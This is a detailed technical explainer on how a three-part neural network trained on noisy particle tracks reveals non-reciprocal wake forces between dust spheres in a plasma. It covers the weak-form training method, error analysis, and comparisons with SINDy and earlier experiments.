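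In the network, the pair force also depends only on the spheres' present positions. If a sphere's charge lags behind changes in its height, as Yu's thesis suggests, a rising sphere and a falling one have slightly different charges at the same height. The network has no input that distinguishes them, so it would predict the average force for both.

### Keeping drag, environment and pair forces apart

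A good fit to the acceleration shows that the sum of the terms is right. Yu and colleagues point out that the individual terms could still be wrong, with an error in one cancelling an error in another. To reduce this risk, they made the networks share as few inputs as possible. The environment network receives a sphere's x and y coordinates directly, but the pair network receives only the separation between spheres. Velocity appears only in the drag term.

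The drag term is the most restricted of the three. It always points against the motion and grows in proportion to the speed, and the network supplies only the coefficient γ. This form comes from Epstein's law for a sphere in a thin gas. For the plastic spheres in argon, the law gives:

γ = 12.2 P / d

Here P is the gas pressure in pascals, d is the sphere's diameter in micrometres, and γ is the drag coefficient per second. At 1 pascal, γ is about 1.5 per second for an 8.00 µm sphere and 0.95 for a 12.8 µm sphere. The law applies when the spheres move much more slowly than the gas atoms. A sphere that circles 3 mm from the centre every half second travels at about 4 cm per second, about a ten-thousandth of the typical speed of an argon atom at room temperature (calculated here). A drag term that grows with the square of the speed would therefore be negligible.

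The team could have calculated γ from Epstein's law if they had known each sphere's diameter. Instead, they fitted γ to the data, which gave them an estimate of each sphere's size that did not come from the pair forces. They later used this estimate to check the masses.

A separate velocity input is not enough to determine the drag. In a rotating crystal, every sphere that passes a given point has the same velocity and therefore the same drag. The environment network could then include all of the drag in its own output, and γ could take any value. Disorderly motion solves this problem because spheres pass the same point at different speeds and in different directions. Along with the need for varying separations, this is why the experiments needed at least about nine spheres.

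The environment network has two independent outputs, one for the force in each horizontal direction. Calculating the force from the slope of a single energy map would have assumed that the force conserves energy. It doesn't, because the swirling ions push a sphere forwards all the way round a circle, and the sphere returns to its starting point with more energy than it had. The network does assume that the environment stays the same throughout the recording, since time is not one of its inputs. A slow drift in the plasma would make the fit worse on stretches of the recording left out of training.

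One ambiguity between the pair forces and the environment remains even with this careful choice of inputs. Suppose that training adds to every pair force a small false repulsion that grows in proportion to distance, with strength k. For N spheres, the extra terms on sphere i add up to:

Σⱼ k(ρᵢ − ρⱼ) = kN(ρᵢ − R)

Here ρᵢ is the horizontal position of sphere i, and R is the average position of all the spheres. If R stays fixed, the false repulsion is the same as an outward push from the centre of the cloud, and the environment network can cancel it exactly with an equal inward pull. The total acceleration does not change, so the fit remains just as good. The error can be detected only when the average position moves. This derivation is not from the paper, and it assumes that k is the same for all pairs. In the trained network, the error would appear as a pair force that does not fall towards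 zero at large separations. The structure does not require the pair force to vanish there, so a curve that does fall towards zero is some evidence that training has divided the forces correctly.

### Average height as a stand-in for mass

The team labeled each sphere by its average height because its mass, the natural label, was unknown. Heavier spheres have a lower average height. Each sphere bobs up and down more than 1,200 times during the recording, so its position at any moment has little influence on the average.

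The team could also have given each sphere an arbitrary number and let training find its properties separately. Labeling the spheres by average height gives similar spheres similar labels. What training finds about one small sphere then also applies to other small spheres, and the 15 spheres contribute to one smooth relationship between size and force.

The label orders the spheres by mass without giving their masses, so the 0.4 mm height difference between the heaviest and lightest spheres in the 15-sphere experiment could correspond to a twofold or tenfold difference in mass. The drag network has to learn the drag coefficient that corresponds to each height. The scale also applies to only one experiment, because a change in gas pressure or radio-frequency power moves all the spheres up or down. A network trained on one recording would be inaccurate for the spheres in another, and the team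 trained new networks for each experiment.

A more serious problem is that a sphere's level depends on the ratio of its charge to its mass, not just its mass. This makes no difference if each sphere's charge depends only on its size, because the heights still put the spheres in order of mass. But a chipped sphere, or one with another speck of dust stuck to it, might float at the same level as an intact sphere of different mass. The network would then have to use the same drag coefficient and pair forces for both, so its errors in acceleration would be larger for those two spheres than for the rest.

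A sphere's average height is also closely related to another input, its momentary height. The data contain few examples of a light sphere at the usual level of a heavy one, so the model's estimate of the force there relies on those few examples and on the smoothness of the fitted curve. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to positions represented in the experimental data.

### Why the model leaves out vertical forces

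The forces that hold a sphere at its height are about 100 times as strong as the others, so the team would need to know these stronger forces to better than 1% to detect a pair force in the vertical motion.

The averaging adds to the difficulty because each 0.08-second window contains two complete vertical oscillations at 25 Hz, whose accelerations nearly cancel. Only about 3% of the vertical acceleration would remain, compared with about 98% for horizontal motion at 2 Hz (calculated here from the shape of the window). A shorter window would preserve more of the oscillation but let through more noise.

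The model takes the spheres' heights as measured inputs and has no equation for how they change. The trained network can give the horizontal forces for any arrangement similar to those in the recording, but it cannot simulate the cloud in three dimensions without a separate account of the vertical motion. It also leaves out the vertical part of the wakes' effect. For example, when one sphere is directly above another, the wake pulls the lower sphere straight up, but the horizontal force in the model is zero.

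### Alternatives to the three-network design

Many machine-learning models in physics predict how a system will move next. Yu describes one that compressed a video of a campfire into a few variables, fitted an equation to their changes, and closely reproduced later frames. He compares such models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that accurately predicted the positions of the planets while placing the Earth at the centre. A good forecast does not show that the forces inside a model are real, and this also applies to the Emory network, which predicts accelerations. However, the network's separate terms have physical meanings, so researchers can compare a mass obtained from the pair forces with one obtained from drag.

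Training on simulations, as in the 2022 study of one and two spheres, was poorly suited to the new task. Simulating the tracks requires first choosing a formula for the force, but the physicists were trying to find how the force varied with separation and height. The earlier models also worked only close to the resting positions.

Other researchers had inferred forces from real particle tracks with graph neural networks, which treat particles as points joined by links and apply the same function to every link. The Emory design also applies one function to every pair of particles and adds up the results. According to Yu and colleagues, however, the existing work on experimental data assumed that all particles were identical and found an average force. In a mixture, the average can be wrong for every particle. In a made-up example, if spheres of 1.65 and 0.40 nanograms repel each other equally,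 the lighter one accelerates 4.1 times as much as the heavier one. A model with one average value would give both spheres 2.6 times the heavier one's actual acceleration, which is far too much for the heavier sphere and too little for the lighter one.

Underdamped Langevin inference has the same limitation. This method fits an equation with forces, drag and random kicks directly to noisy tracks, without a neural network. Yu had tried it on single spheres almost at rest. It could estimate the strength of the trap, though less accurately than the models trained on simulations. Its values for the drag coefficient varied wildly and were sometimes negative, which would mean that the gas was speeding the spheres up. Random kicks dominated those tracks, so the result does not show how the method would perform on the vigorous motion in the later experiments. Yu and colleagues said they knew of no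 other way to infer forces that treated particles as individuals.

Sparse regression aims instead to produce a formula. The best-known version, Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), starts with a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy. It fits the data with a weighted sum of these terms and removes those with small weights until a short equation remains. Yu notes that the method recovers the Lorenz equations, a standard test case for chaotic motion, extremely well, but that every term in those equations is a simple product already in the library. In an experiment, the true force may not match any term the researchers included. Enlarging the library only partly solves this problem. For the pair network's five inputs, polynomials up to the fourth degree already have 126 terms by this report's count, and none has the shape of a screened Coulomb force.

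In March 2026, Howe and colleagues published what they believed to be the first use of SINDy on a dusty plasma, with simulated data. They calculated 200 trajectories of two identical particles that repelled each other with the screened Coulomb force, and added random errors to the positions. With distance r measured in screening lengths, the correct equation was:

d²r/dt² = A (e⁻ʳ/r + e⁻ʳ/r²)

The library's ten terms included the two correct ones, similar terms with higher powers of r, and unphysical terms that depended on velocity, which the method was supposed to reject. With position errors of a tenth of a screening length, a version of SINDy that avoids differentiating the noisy data found both correct terms. Their coefficients were 0.967A and 0.962A instead of A, the constant that sets the strength of the repulsion. The ordinary version found only one of them, with a coefficient of 0.586A,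 and added an incorrect velocity term. Even the better version sometimes kept a small extra term in e⁻ʳ/r³, because the curves in the library are so similar that they are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

This was a much easier problem than the one in the Emory chamber. The simulation had only two particles, which were identical and exerted equal and opposite forces on each other. The screening length was also known in advance, because all distances were expressed as multiples of it. In an experiment, the screening length is unknown and appears inside the exponential, so a method that only adjusts the weights of fixed terms cannot fit it. Researchers would have to include many copies of each term with different screening lengths, and these would resemble one another even more closely. Howe and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to two particles with reciprocal forces, and they credit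 the Emory network with handling non-reciprocal ones.

Howe and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a fitted equation, by how well it predicted new trajectories and by how close its coefficients were to the true ones. Across 100 equations, they found no correlation between the two, which supports Yu's point about epicycles. However, all of these equations came from settings that usually recover the correct terms, so the comparison is weak evidence about badly wrong models.

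SINDy is fast and produces an equation that a physicist can inspect term by term. The fits by Howe and colleagues took at most about two minutes. The Emory network gives a force for each combination of separation, heights and sizes, but no equation. To obtain charges and screening lengths, the Emory team had to fit the screened Coulomb formula to the network's force curves.

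## Training on noisy positions and testing the fit

Training the three networks requires comparing the forces they predict with the measured acceleration of each sphere. But the film records only the spheres' positions, 200 times a second. Calculating acceleration from positions requires differentiating twice, and each differentiation magnifies the tracking errors.

### Why the film does not give the acceleration directly

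The simplest estimate of acceleration uses a sphere's positions in three successive sweeps of the laser, x₋, x₀ and x₊:

a ≈ (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋) / Δ²

Here Δ is the time between sweeps, 0.005 seconds. This formula, the second difference, measures how far the middle position lies from the midpoint of its neighbours. It is zero for a sphere moving at constant velocity.

Suppose each position has an independent random error of 5 µm. Yu and colleagues added errors of this size to their simulated tracks to imitate tracking error, and they estimated a similar error, 4 µm, in the 2022 study. The squares of independent errors add, and 1² + 2² + 1² = 6, so the error in the bracket is √6 × 5 µm, or about 12 µm. Dividing by Δ² gives an error of about 490 mm/s² in the acceleration.

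In the team's simulation, one small sphere accelerates another by about 280 mm/s² when they are 0.5 mm apart. The noise would be almost twice as large as the effect the physicists wanted to measure, because the time step is too short. In 0.005 seconds, that acceleration shifts a sphere by 3.5 µm, which is less than the error in its position, compared with more than 200 µm in 0.04 seconds. (The error estimates in these paragraphs and the figure of 280 mm/s² were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.)

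Errors in velocity matter much less because calculating velocity requires differentiating position only once. The same position error gives a velocity error of about 0.7 mm/s, which produces an error of about 1 mm/s² in the drag term when multiplied by the drag coefficient.

The team applied the same averaging to the forces as to the motion so that the networks would not learn forces that were too weak. Smoothing the tracks before differentiating them would have caused this error, because smoothing also flattens the sharp turns that spheres make when they pass close to each other. The measured accelerations would then be too small when the pair forces are strongest.

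### The weak form

An equation of motion that holds at every instant also holds on average over any short stretch of time. Mathematicians call the averaged version the weak form. Yu and colleagues took the method from *Robust and optimal sparse regression for nonlinear PDE models* (Gurevich, Reinbold and Grigoriev, 2019), which used it to find equations for quantities that vary in both space and time, such as the flow of a fluid.

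For one horizontal direction, the equation of motion is ẍ = f − γẋ. Each dot stands for a differentiation with respect to time, and f is the sum of the pair forces and the environmental force, divided by the sphere's mass. The derivation has three steps:

1. Multiply the equation by a window function w(t), which is positive during a short window and zero outside it, and integrate over the window:

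   ∫ wẍ dt = ∫ wf dt − γ ∫ wẋ dt

2. Integrate the left side by parts. The product rule for derivatives gives

   ∫ wẍ dt = [wẋ] − ∫ ẇẋ dt

The square bracket is the value of wẋ at the end of the window minus its value at the start. It vanishes if w is zero at both ends.

3. Integrate by parts again. If the slope ẇ is also zero at both ends, the new bracket vanishes too, and

   ∫ wẍ dt = ∫ ẅx dt

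The velocity term needs only one such step, which gives ∫ wẋ dt = −∫ ẇx dt. The equation of motion becomes:

∫ ẅx dt = ∫ wf dt + γ ∫ ẇx dt

The sphere's position x now appears without any dots. All the differentiation falls on w, which the physicists chose themselves and know exactly.

They used a window with the shape

w ∝ (1 − s²)²

where s runs from −1 at the start of the window to 1 at the end. The function and its slope, which is proportional to −4s(1 − s²), are both zero at s = ±1, as the derivation requires. The second derivative is proportional to 12s² − 4, which is negative in the middle of the window and positive near the ends. The left side of the equation therefore adds the positions near the two ends and subtracts those in the middle. It works like a second difference, but spreads the comparison over many frames.

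In the experiment, the window lasted 0.08 seconds, or 16 time steps, and included 17 positions. The computer replaces each integral with a weighted sum over these frames. The preprint prints the limits of this sum twice as far apart as they should be, but Yu's thesis has the correct ones. With the same 5 µm error in each position, the error in the averaged acceleration is about 5 mm/s², roughly a ninetieth of the error in the second difference. Part of the improvement comes from averaging many frames, but most comes from giving the sphere more time to move.

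The forces still depend on noisy positions, but the noise has little effect on them. If two spheres are 0.5 mm apart and each position is off by 5 µm, the force changes by about 4%, or 10 mm/s², and averaging over the window reduces this error further.

*Using Noisy or Incomplete Data to Discover Models of Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2019) notes that the method can leave some derivatives in nonlinear terms. In the Emory model, every derivative disappears because drag is proportional to velocity and each sphere has a constant drag coefficient. If the coefficient varied with height, or if drag were an arbitrary function of velocity, the network would need the noisy velocity as an input.

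### How long the window should be

A longer window reduces the noise but averages away fast motion. Gurevich and colleagues derived how the accuracy of a fitted equation depends on the noise, the resolution of the data and the settings of the weak form. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026), which uses the weak form to search for equations, lists the choice of window functions as one of the remaining sources of uncertainty.

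For the Emory recordings, the trade-off can be calculated from the shape of the window. The table assumes a position error of 5 µm, and the last two columns give the share of an oscillation's acceleration that survives the averaging:

| Method | Error in acceleration (mm/s²) | Share left at 2 Hz | Share left at 25 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second difference | 490 | over 99% | 95% |
| 0.02 s window | 117 | over 99% | 86% |
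| 0.04 s window | 27 | over 99% | 46% |
| 0.08 s window (used by the team) | 5 | 98% | 3% |
| 0.16 s window | 1 | 93% | under 1% |

The 0.08-second window suits the horizontal motion, which is at a few hertz, but it spans two oscillations of the 25 Hz vertical motion and averages them out. Measuring the vertical forces would take a window of about 0.02 seconds. The 2022 study estimated the error in height at about 16 µm, three times the horizontal error used in the table. With the shorter window, the error in vertical acceleration would be about 370 mm/s², more than the acceleration caused by the pair force between two small spheres 0.5 mm apart.

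Yu proposes using a faster camera and scanning the laser 500 times a second to make the vertical forces measurable. The extra frames would reduce the random error by a factor of about 1.6 for a window of the same length (calculated here).

Although the window hides the vertical acceleration, the networks still use the changing heights. For each window, the computer calculates the horizontal forces at 15 moments, using each sphere's height at that moment, and then averages them. It skips the first and last frames because w is zero there. If two spheres repel each other more strongly when both are low, this affects the average even though they rise and fall twice within the window.

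### The loss function and the training

Training begins with random weights. The computer calculates the averaged forces, compares them with the averaged accelerations, and combines the differences into a single number, the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times.

The usual loss is the average of the squared errors. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, which is a problem when some of them come from tracking mistakes. Suppose the tracking program puts a sphere 0.5 mm from its true position in a single frame. The mistake affects all 17 windows that contain the frame, and in some of them it creates a false acceleration of about 250 mm/s². With a squared loss, training would distort the force curves to fit these few points.

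The team used the Huber loss instead. In its standard form, for an error e and a threshold δ, it is:

H = e²/2 if |e| is at most δ

H = δ(|e| − δ/2) if |e| is larger than δ

The loss grows with the square of the error up to the threshold and linearly beyond it. An error ten times the threshold counts 19 times as much as an error at the threshold. With a squared loss, it would count 100 times as much.

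Yu and colleagues set the threshold δ to a quarter of the root-mean-square acceleration in the recording. They expected errors of up to about 10%, so δ is about 2.5 times the largest expected error, though they call this choice arbitrary. A lower threshold would reduce the influence of tracking mistakes, but also of real events that the model fits badly, such as unusually close encounters.

The two averages that contain only positions, ∫ ẅx dt and ∫ ẇx dt, do not depend on the network weights, so the computer calculates them once before training. Most of the computation during training goes to the pair forces. Fifteen spheres have 210 pair forces at each moment, and each window needs them at 15 moments, so one pass through the training data takes about 28 million evaluations of the pair network (this count is not in the paper).

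The number of pair forces, and with it the computing time, grows roughly with the square of the number of spheres. If the two to three hours that Yu and colleagues report for a desktop computer apply to 15 spheres, a cloud of 100 would take about five days. Ignoring the forces between distant spheres would make the time grow only in proportion to the total number of spheres, but would somewhat reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues consider computing time a smaller obstacle than keeping track of which sphere is which in a larger cloud.

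### Testing on stretches left out of training

A flexible network can fit its training data well by memorising the noise. To check for this, the team used ten-fold cross-validation. They cut each recording into ten consecutive stretches and trained ten models, each on nine of the stretches. They tested each model on the stretch left out of its training and averaged the ten scores. For the 15-sphere experiment, each test stretch lasted 4.94 seconds.

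The stretches have to be consecutive because neighbouring windows share most of their frames. If the team had picked test moments at random, almost all of them would have had near-copies in the training data, and a model that had memorised the noise could have scored well. With consecutive stretches, only the test windows next to a boundary, about 3% of the total, share any frames with the training data. A sphere that circles the centre every half second completes about ten laps in a test stretch, so most of the arrangements in that stretch don't appear in the training data. A substantial drift in the plasma during the recording would also have lowered the scores.

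Information from the test data still reaches the model in two small ways. The size identifier is averaged over the whole recording, including the test stretch. This should make almost no difference, since leaving out a tenth of the recording would hardly change the average. Researchers can also raise a test score by trying many designs and keeping the one that does best. Yu tried different settings, but they changed the score by only about 0.001. Because of a typing error, two of the networks used a different nonlinear function from the one Yu intended. Yu noticed the mistake after training several models and kept the function because it worked equally well.

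### What an R² above 0.99 means

The score is R², the share of the variation in measured acceleration that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared acceleration)

Both averages cover every sphere, both horizontal directions and all the test windows. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts zero acceleration scores 0. The score does not use the Huber loss, so tracking mistakes count in full.

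Because R² compares squares, an R² of 0.99 does not mean that the predictions are accurate to 1%. The typical error, as a share of the typical acceleration, is √(1 − R²). If R² is 0.99, that is 10%. The scores for the five experiments are from Yu and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them here:

| Number of spheres | R² on the test stretches | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
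| 10 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

The largest cloud has the best score, so the fit does not get worse as the number of spheres grows. The two best scores come from the two experiments in which the spheres moved least vertically. Forces that change with height may be harder to learn, but five experiments that also differed in other ways are too few to establish this.

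Random tracking errors probably explain only a small part of the remaining error in the 15-sphere experiment. If a typical sphere circled the centre every half second at a distance of 3 mm, as in the demonstration by Yu and Burton, an error of 9% in its acceleration would be about 30 mm/s² in each direction. Position errors of 5 µm contribute about 5 mm/s², or around 3% of the squared error. Random kicks from gas atoms contribute less than 1 mm/s². The rest must come from larger tracking errors, fluctuations in the plasma or forces that the model cannot represent. The team's simulation supports this estimate. Its spheres moved under known forces, and R² was 0.9989 with the same 5 µm error in the positions. The real experiments left a share of the variation unexplained that was three to eight times as large.

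R² is an average, and the error can be much larger for particular spheres. Yu and Burton found that the lighter spheres, which float higher, always moved further horizontally than the rest. Spheres with large accelerations dominate both averages in the formula, so R² reflects the fit for light spheres more than for heavy ones. For a heavy sphere with half the typical acceleration, the same error of 30 mm/s² would be 18%.

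Rare situations also have little effect on R². As a made-up example, a certain kind of encounter, such as two spheres passing 0.5 mm apart at very different heights, might make up 1% of the data. If the model completely missed a pair force of 280 mm/s² in those encounters, R² would fall by less than 0.004, assuming the same typical acceleration. But the non-reciprocal forces appear in exactly this kind of encounter.

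When two small spheres in the simulation are 1.2 mm apart, the pair force is only about 19 mm/s², less than the typical error in the 15-sphere experiment. Training can still detect a force this weak if the errors are random and cancel over thousands of encounters, but not if they always point the same way. Yu and colleagues treat about 1.2 mm as the limit of their model and do not rely on pair forces beyond it.

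The score also applies only to the sum of the pair forces, the environmental force and drag, so the team checked them separately. It does not show how much of the fit depends on the pair forces. Training a model without the pair network and seeing how far the score fell would help to show this.

Finally, the test uses other moments of the same recording, with the same spheres in the same plasma. The five scores show that the method worked five times, but they don't show whether a force law learned in one experiment would hold in the next. The test also doesn't measure how well the model forecasts motion. The model receives the measured positions at every moment and predicts only the acceleration at that moment, so its errors can't build up over time.

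### What the error bars include

The paper's error bar for each force, charge or mass is the standard deviation of the ten models' results. It reflects differences between training runs and changes in the plasma over the recording.

These error bars are probably too small even as a measure of random error, because any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training stretches. For a simple average calculated this way, the true random error is almost three times the standard deviation of the ten results. The factor may differ for a neural network, because its random starting weights also add scatter.

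Yu and colleagues state that the error bars leave out the model's bias, meaning any error that all ten models share. All ten are built on the assumptions that forces act between pairs, that the ion wake lies directly below its sphere and that a sphere's average height identifies its size. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the ten models can still give nearly the same wrong force. Similarly, if an error in the images' length scale made every distance 2% too large, every acceleration would also be 2% too large, and neither R² nor the error bars would reveal it.

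## Reading the non-reciprocal forces off the trained network

After training, the pair network gives a force for any five input values. Yu and colleagues kept the heights of two spheres fixed, changed the distance between them in small steps, and used the network to calculate the horizontal force on each one, a test that would be impossible in the chamber.

### How to query the network

For two spheres labelled 1 and 2, the procedure is:

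1. Pick the spheres from the recording. This fixes their size identifiers, s₁ and s₂.
2. Choose a height for each, z₁ and z₂.
3. Enter a separation ρ with the heights and identifiers, sphere 1 first. Dividing the output by ρ gives f₁₂, the reduced force on sphere 1.
4. Enter the same numbers with sphere 2 first to get f₂₁, the reduced force on sphere 2.
5. Repeat for other separations and for all ten trained models. The average of the ten results is a point on the force curve.

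If g is the output of the pair network, the two forces are:

f₁₂ = g(ρ, z₁, z₂, s₁, s₂) / ρ

f₂₁ = g(ρ, z₂, z₁, s₂, s₁) / ρ

The calculation leaves out the other 13 spheres, the environment and the drag. Heights are measured from a level inside the cloud, so a negative height only means a position low in the cloud.

### Two similar spheres at different heights

Yu and colleagues first chose two of the lightest spheres in the 15-sphere experiment. Their average heights were 0.234 and 0.232 mm, so their masses should be almost equal, and the ratio of their reduced forces is also the ratio of the forces themselves.

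With sphere 1 at 0.15 mm and sphere 2 at 0.30 mm, the spheres repel each other unequally. The difference is clear at separations below 0.6 mm. At the shortest separation, the push on the upper sphere is about twice the push on the lower one.

When the spheres are further apart in height, at 0.05 and 0.35 mm, the upper sphere attracts the lower one sideways instead of repelling it, while the lower sphere still repels the upper one. Both forces then point in the same horizontal direction, so the lower sphere follows the upper one.

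Treating each ion wake as a positive point charge is enough to produce this pattern. Let the wake be at a distance h below its sphere, with a fraction c of the sphere's own charge, and let Δ be the difference in height between the spheres. Without screening, and leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the horizontal pushes are:

push on lower sphere = ρ/(ρ² + Δ²)^(3/2) − cρ/(ρ² + (Δ − h)²)^(3/2)

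push on upper sphere = ρ/(ρ² + Δ²)^(3/2) − cρ/(ρ² + (Δ + h)²)^(3/2)

The first term, the repulsion between the spheres, is the same in both lines. The second is the pull of the other sphere's wake. The upper sphere's wake is a vertical distance Δ − h from the lower sphere, while the lower sphere's wake is Δ + h from the upper one.

The table applies these formulas to the height differences that Yu and colleagues chose, at a separation of 0.3 mm. The wake is 0.3 mm below its sphere and has half the sphere's charge. These two wake values were chosen for this report to reproduce the pattern and are not measurements.

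| Difference in height (mm) | Lower sphere to upper sphere's wake (mm) | Upper sphere to lower sphere's wake (mm) | Push on lower sphere | Push on upper sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −1.6 | 3.4 |

At a height difference of 0.15 mm, the lower sphere is equally far from the upper sphere and from its wake, so a wake with half the charge cancels half of the repulsion. At 0.30 mm, the wake is level with the lower sphere and closer to it than the upper sphere is. All of the wake's pull is sideways, while part of the upper sphere's repulsion points downwards, so the net sideways force is attractive.

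The calculation also suggests why the difference between the two pushes is hard to see at larger separations. For particles 0.15 mm apart in height, it shrinks from 3.0 at a separation of 0.3 mm to less than 0.6 at 0.6 mm.

The result depends strongly on where the wake is. In their simulations of small clusters, Shu and colleagues placed the wake only about 0.14 mm below each particle. If the wake there has 40% of the particle's charge, a value from the same simulations, the formulas give a ratio of 1.8 for the smaller height difference, close to the measured factor of 2. But for the larger height difference, the formulas give attraction only at separations below about 0.22 mm. A real wake is also a cloud rather than a point, so in their own simulation Yu and colleagues used a formula in which the wake's energy levels off near its centre instead of growing without limit.

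Two other effects could change the forces but would not by themselves make them unequal. A sphere deeper in the sheath has more charge, and a sphere inside another's wake may have less. Both forces contain the product of the two charges, so a change in either charge strengthens or weakens both forces equally.

### The leading and the trailing boat

In the team's comparison with two boats, the streaming ions correspond to the water. The spheres move upwards relative to the ions, so the upper sphere corresponds to the leading boat and the lower one to the boat trailing in its wake.

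Nemenman says in Emory University's account that the leading particle attracts the trailing one, while the trailing particle always repels the leader. The curves support the claim about the trailing particle, but they show the leader attracting it only at some positions. With the particles at 0.15 and 0.30 mm, the leader repels the trailing particle, though less than it would without the wake.

### How directly the data show the difference

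The curves for spheres 1 and 2 are less direct than they look. The two spheres have almost the same average height, so they take turns being the upper one as they bob. Each training window averages over two complete oscillations, during which the stronger push goes first to one sphere and then to the other. If the bobbing accounts for most of the vertical motion, only about 3% of the difference between the two forces survives the averaging. (This argument is not in the paper.)

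Pairs of unlike spheres provide better evidence, because the lighter sphere is on top most of the time. The pair network is one smooth function of height and size, so fitting those pairs can also affect the forces it predicts for spheres 1 and 2. If it does, the curves for this similar pair are partly interpolated.

Yu and colleagues report that in their simulation, where the true forces are known, the network's pair force was within 10% of the true one, but this comparison was for spheres at equal heights. For different heights, the main support comes from earlier experiments that used other methods and found the same pattern.

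### Equal heights, and what the network's structure guarantees

When Yu and colleagues set spheres 1 and 2 to the same height, 0.15 mm, the two force curves coincided. Theory predicts this, but the network's structure almost guarantees it, because the spheres' identifiers differ by only 0.002 mm, about 0.5% of the identifiers' range in the experiment.

Comparing spheres 1 and 3, which differ in weight, is more informative. Sphere 3 floated lower, at an average height of −0.053 mm, so it was the heavier of the two. With both at a height of 0.15 mm, the network gave a larger reduced force for the lighter sphere at every separation. The two curves matched after Yu and colleagues multiplied the values for sphere 3 by 2.6.

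If the forces are equal and opposite, Newton's second law requires such a factor:

m₁f₁₃ = m₃f₃₁, so f₁₃ / f₃₁ = m₃ / m₁

The factor is then the ratio of the masses. The network's structure does not force the ratio of the two outputs to stay constant as the separation changes, so the match results from training.

The curves might not have matched if the two spheres had different wakes. Suppose the heavier sphere's wake had 50% of that sphere's charge, the lighter sphere's wake had 30% of its sphere's charge, and each wake was 0.3 mm below its sphere. With the spheres at equal heights, the force on the heavier one would exceed the force on the lighter one by 9% at a separation of 0.3 mm and by 34% at 1.2 mm (calculated here, without screening). Because the difference changes with separation, scaling one curve by a single factor would not make it match the other. The test is less strict at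 large separations, where the forces are weak.

But a constant factor does not prove that the forces are equal. If one force were always 20% stronger than the other, the curves would still match after scaling, but the factor would no longer be the mass ratio. The labelled diameters don't settle the question either. If sphere 1 is one of the five 8.00 µm spheres, as its height suggests, a mass ratio of 2.6 gives sphere 3 a diameter of about 11 µm, which is between two of the labelled sizes. The factor therefore has to be checked against masses obtained another way, from the drag coefficients.

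When two spheres are at equal heights, the forces between them match only in the horizontal direction. Each sphere's wake pulls the other sideways and down. Shu and colleagues point out that the downward pulls add up instead of cancelling, so a net downward force acts on the whole cluster and grows as its particles come together. In their simulations, this force drives the vertical oscillations that help break up the clusters.

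### How the force changes with depth

Yu and colleagues also kept spheres 1 and 2 level with each other, 0.5 mm apart, and moved them up or down together. The force hardly changed in the upper part of the range, but further down it more than doubled within 0.2 mm.

They attribute most of the increase to charge, which should be roughly constant in the main body of the plasma but can rise steeply in the sheath. They therefore interpret the bend in the curve as the boundary of the sheath. The force is proportional to the product of the two charges, so doubling the force requires each charge to grow by about 41% (calculated here) if the screening length stays the same. The screening length also changes near the boundary, so the true increase may be somewhat different.

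An earlier experiment by Carstensen and others found almost no change in a single particle's charge when its height changed by up to 0.4 mm. Lisin, Petrov and colleagues (2020) relied on that result in *Experimental study of the nonreciprocal effective interactions between microparticles* when they analysed a pair of particles in a glass box. Both findings can be right, because the sheath's structure depends on the gas pressure and the power supply. The doubling therefore applies to the Emory plasma, and extending it to other chambers would require a measurement there.

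### The map of the environmental force

The team queried the environment network in a similar way, fixing the height and identifier of sphere 1 and stepping through positions across the cloud. At each position, the network gave the strength and direction of the horizontal force from the surroundings. Drawn as arrows, these forces form a map.

For their simulation, Yu and colleagues described the inward pull of the trap and the push of the swirling ions with a simple formula:

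fₓ = −(1 + β)ω²x + Ω²y

f_y = −(1 − β)ω²y − Ω²x

Here x and y are the distances from the centre, and ω sets the strength of the inward pull. Ω sets the strength of the swirl, which pushes at right angles to the line from the centre. The small number β makes the pull slightly stronger in one direction than the other, and the team included it to match the experiments.

The environment network did not contain this formula and could have represented almost any smooth pattern of arrows, including one with no trap or no circulation. The map shows conditions inside the plasma without a metal probe to disturb them, but it applies only to one sphere at one height. A sphere with a different ratio of charge to mass would have a different map.

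### Earlier measurements of wake forces

Physicists already knew about wake forces before the Emory experiments. According to Lisin and colleagues, the first theories and simulations of wakes in dusty plasmas appeared in 1995 and 1996, and hundreds of theoretical studies followed. Groups led by Takahashi and by Melzer then pushed particles with lasers and showed from the particles' responses that the forces were non-reciprocal.

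*Experiments on particle-particle interactions in dusty plasma crystals*, by physicists at Kiel University, describes the dependence on height that the network later reproduced. Particles in the same horizontal plane repelled each other with a screened Coulomb force, while the net forces between particles at different heights were attractive and non-reciprocal. In 2015, Ivlev and colleagues developed a statistical theory of particles whose forces on each other are not equal and opposite. One consequence is that two layers of such particles can have different temperatures.

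The closest earlier work used collisions. Hebner and Riley (2003), in *Attractive Interactions Between Negatively Charged Dust Particles in a Plasma*, let particles of different masses collide slowly in a simplified geometry. They extracted the attractive and repulsive parts of the force, along with charges and screening lengths, from the trajectories. Hebner (2004), in *Attractive interactions between negatively charged dust particles*, reports calculations and measurements of the wake below a single particle. Physicists had therefore used moving particles of unequal mass before 2025, but Lisin and colleagues note that this approach depended on theoretical models of the electric field and the other external forces.

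Lisin and colleagues avoided such models. They placed two equal spheres, 8.89 µm across, one above the other in a glass box on the electrode. The argon pressure was about 9 to 37 pascals, far higher than at Emory. They filmed the spheres' small random motions for 50 seconds at 250 frames a second and analysed the frequencies.

When the lower sphere drifted sideways, the upper one's wake pulled it back underneath. The lower sphere also had about 25% less charge than the upper one at high power, because the upper sphere focused extra ions onto it. The method gave only the slopes of the forces near the resting positions, not the forces over a range of distances. From the slopes, Lisin and colleagues could estimate the lower sphere's force on the upper one, but they could not estimate the force on the lower sphere because their measurements of the confining forces were not accurate enough.

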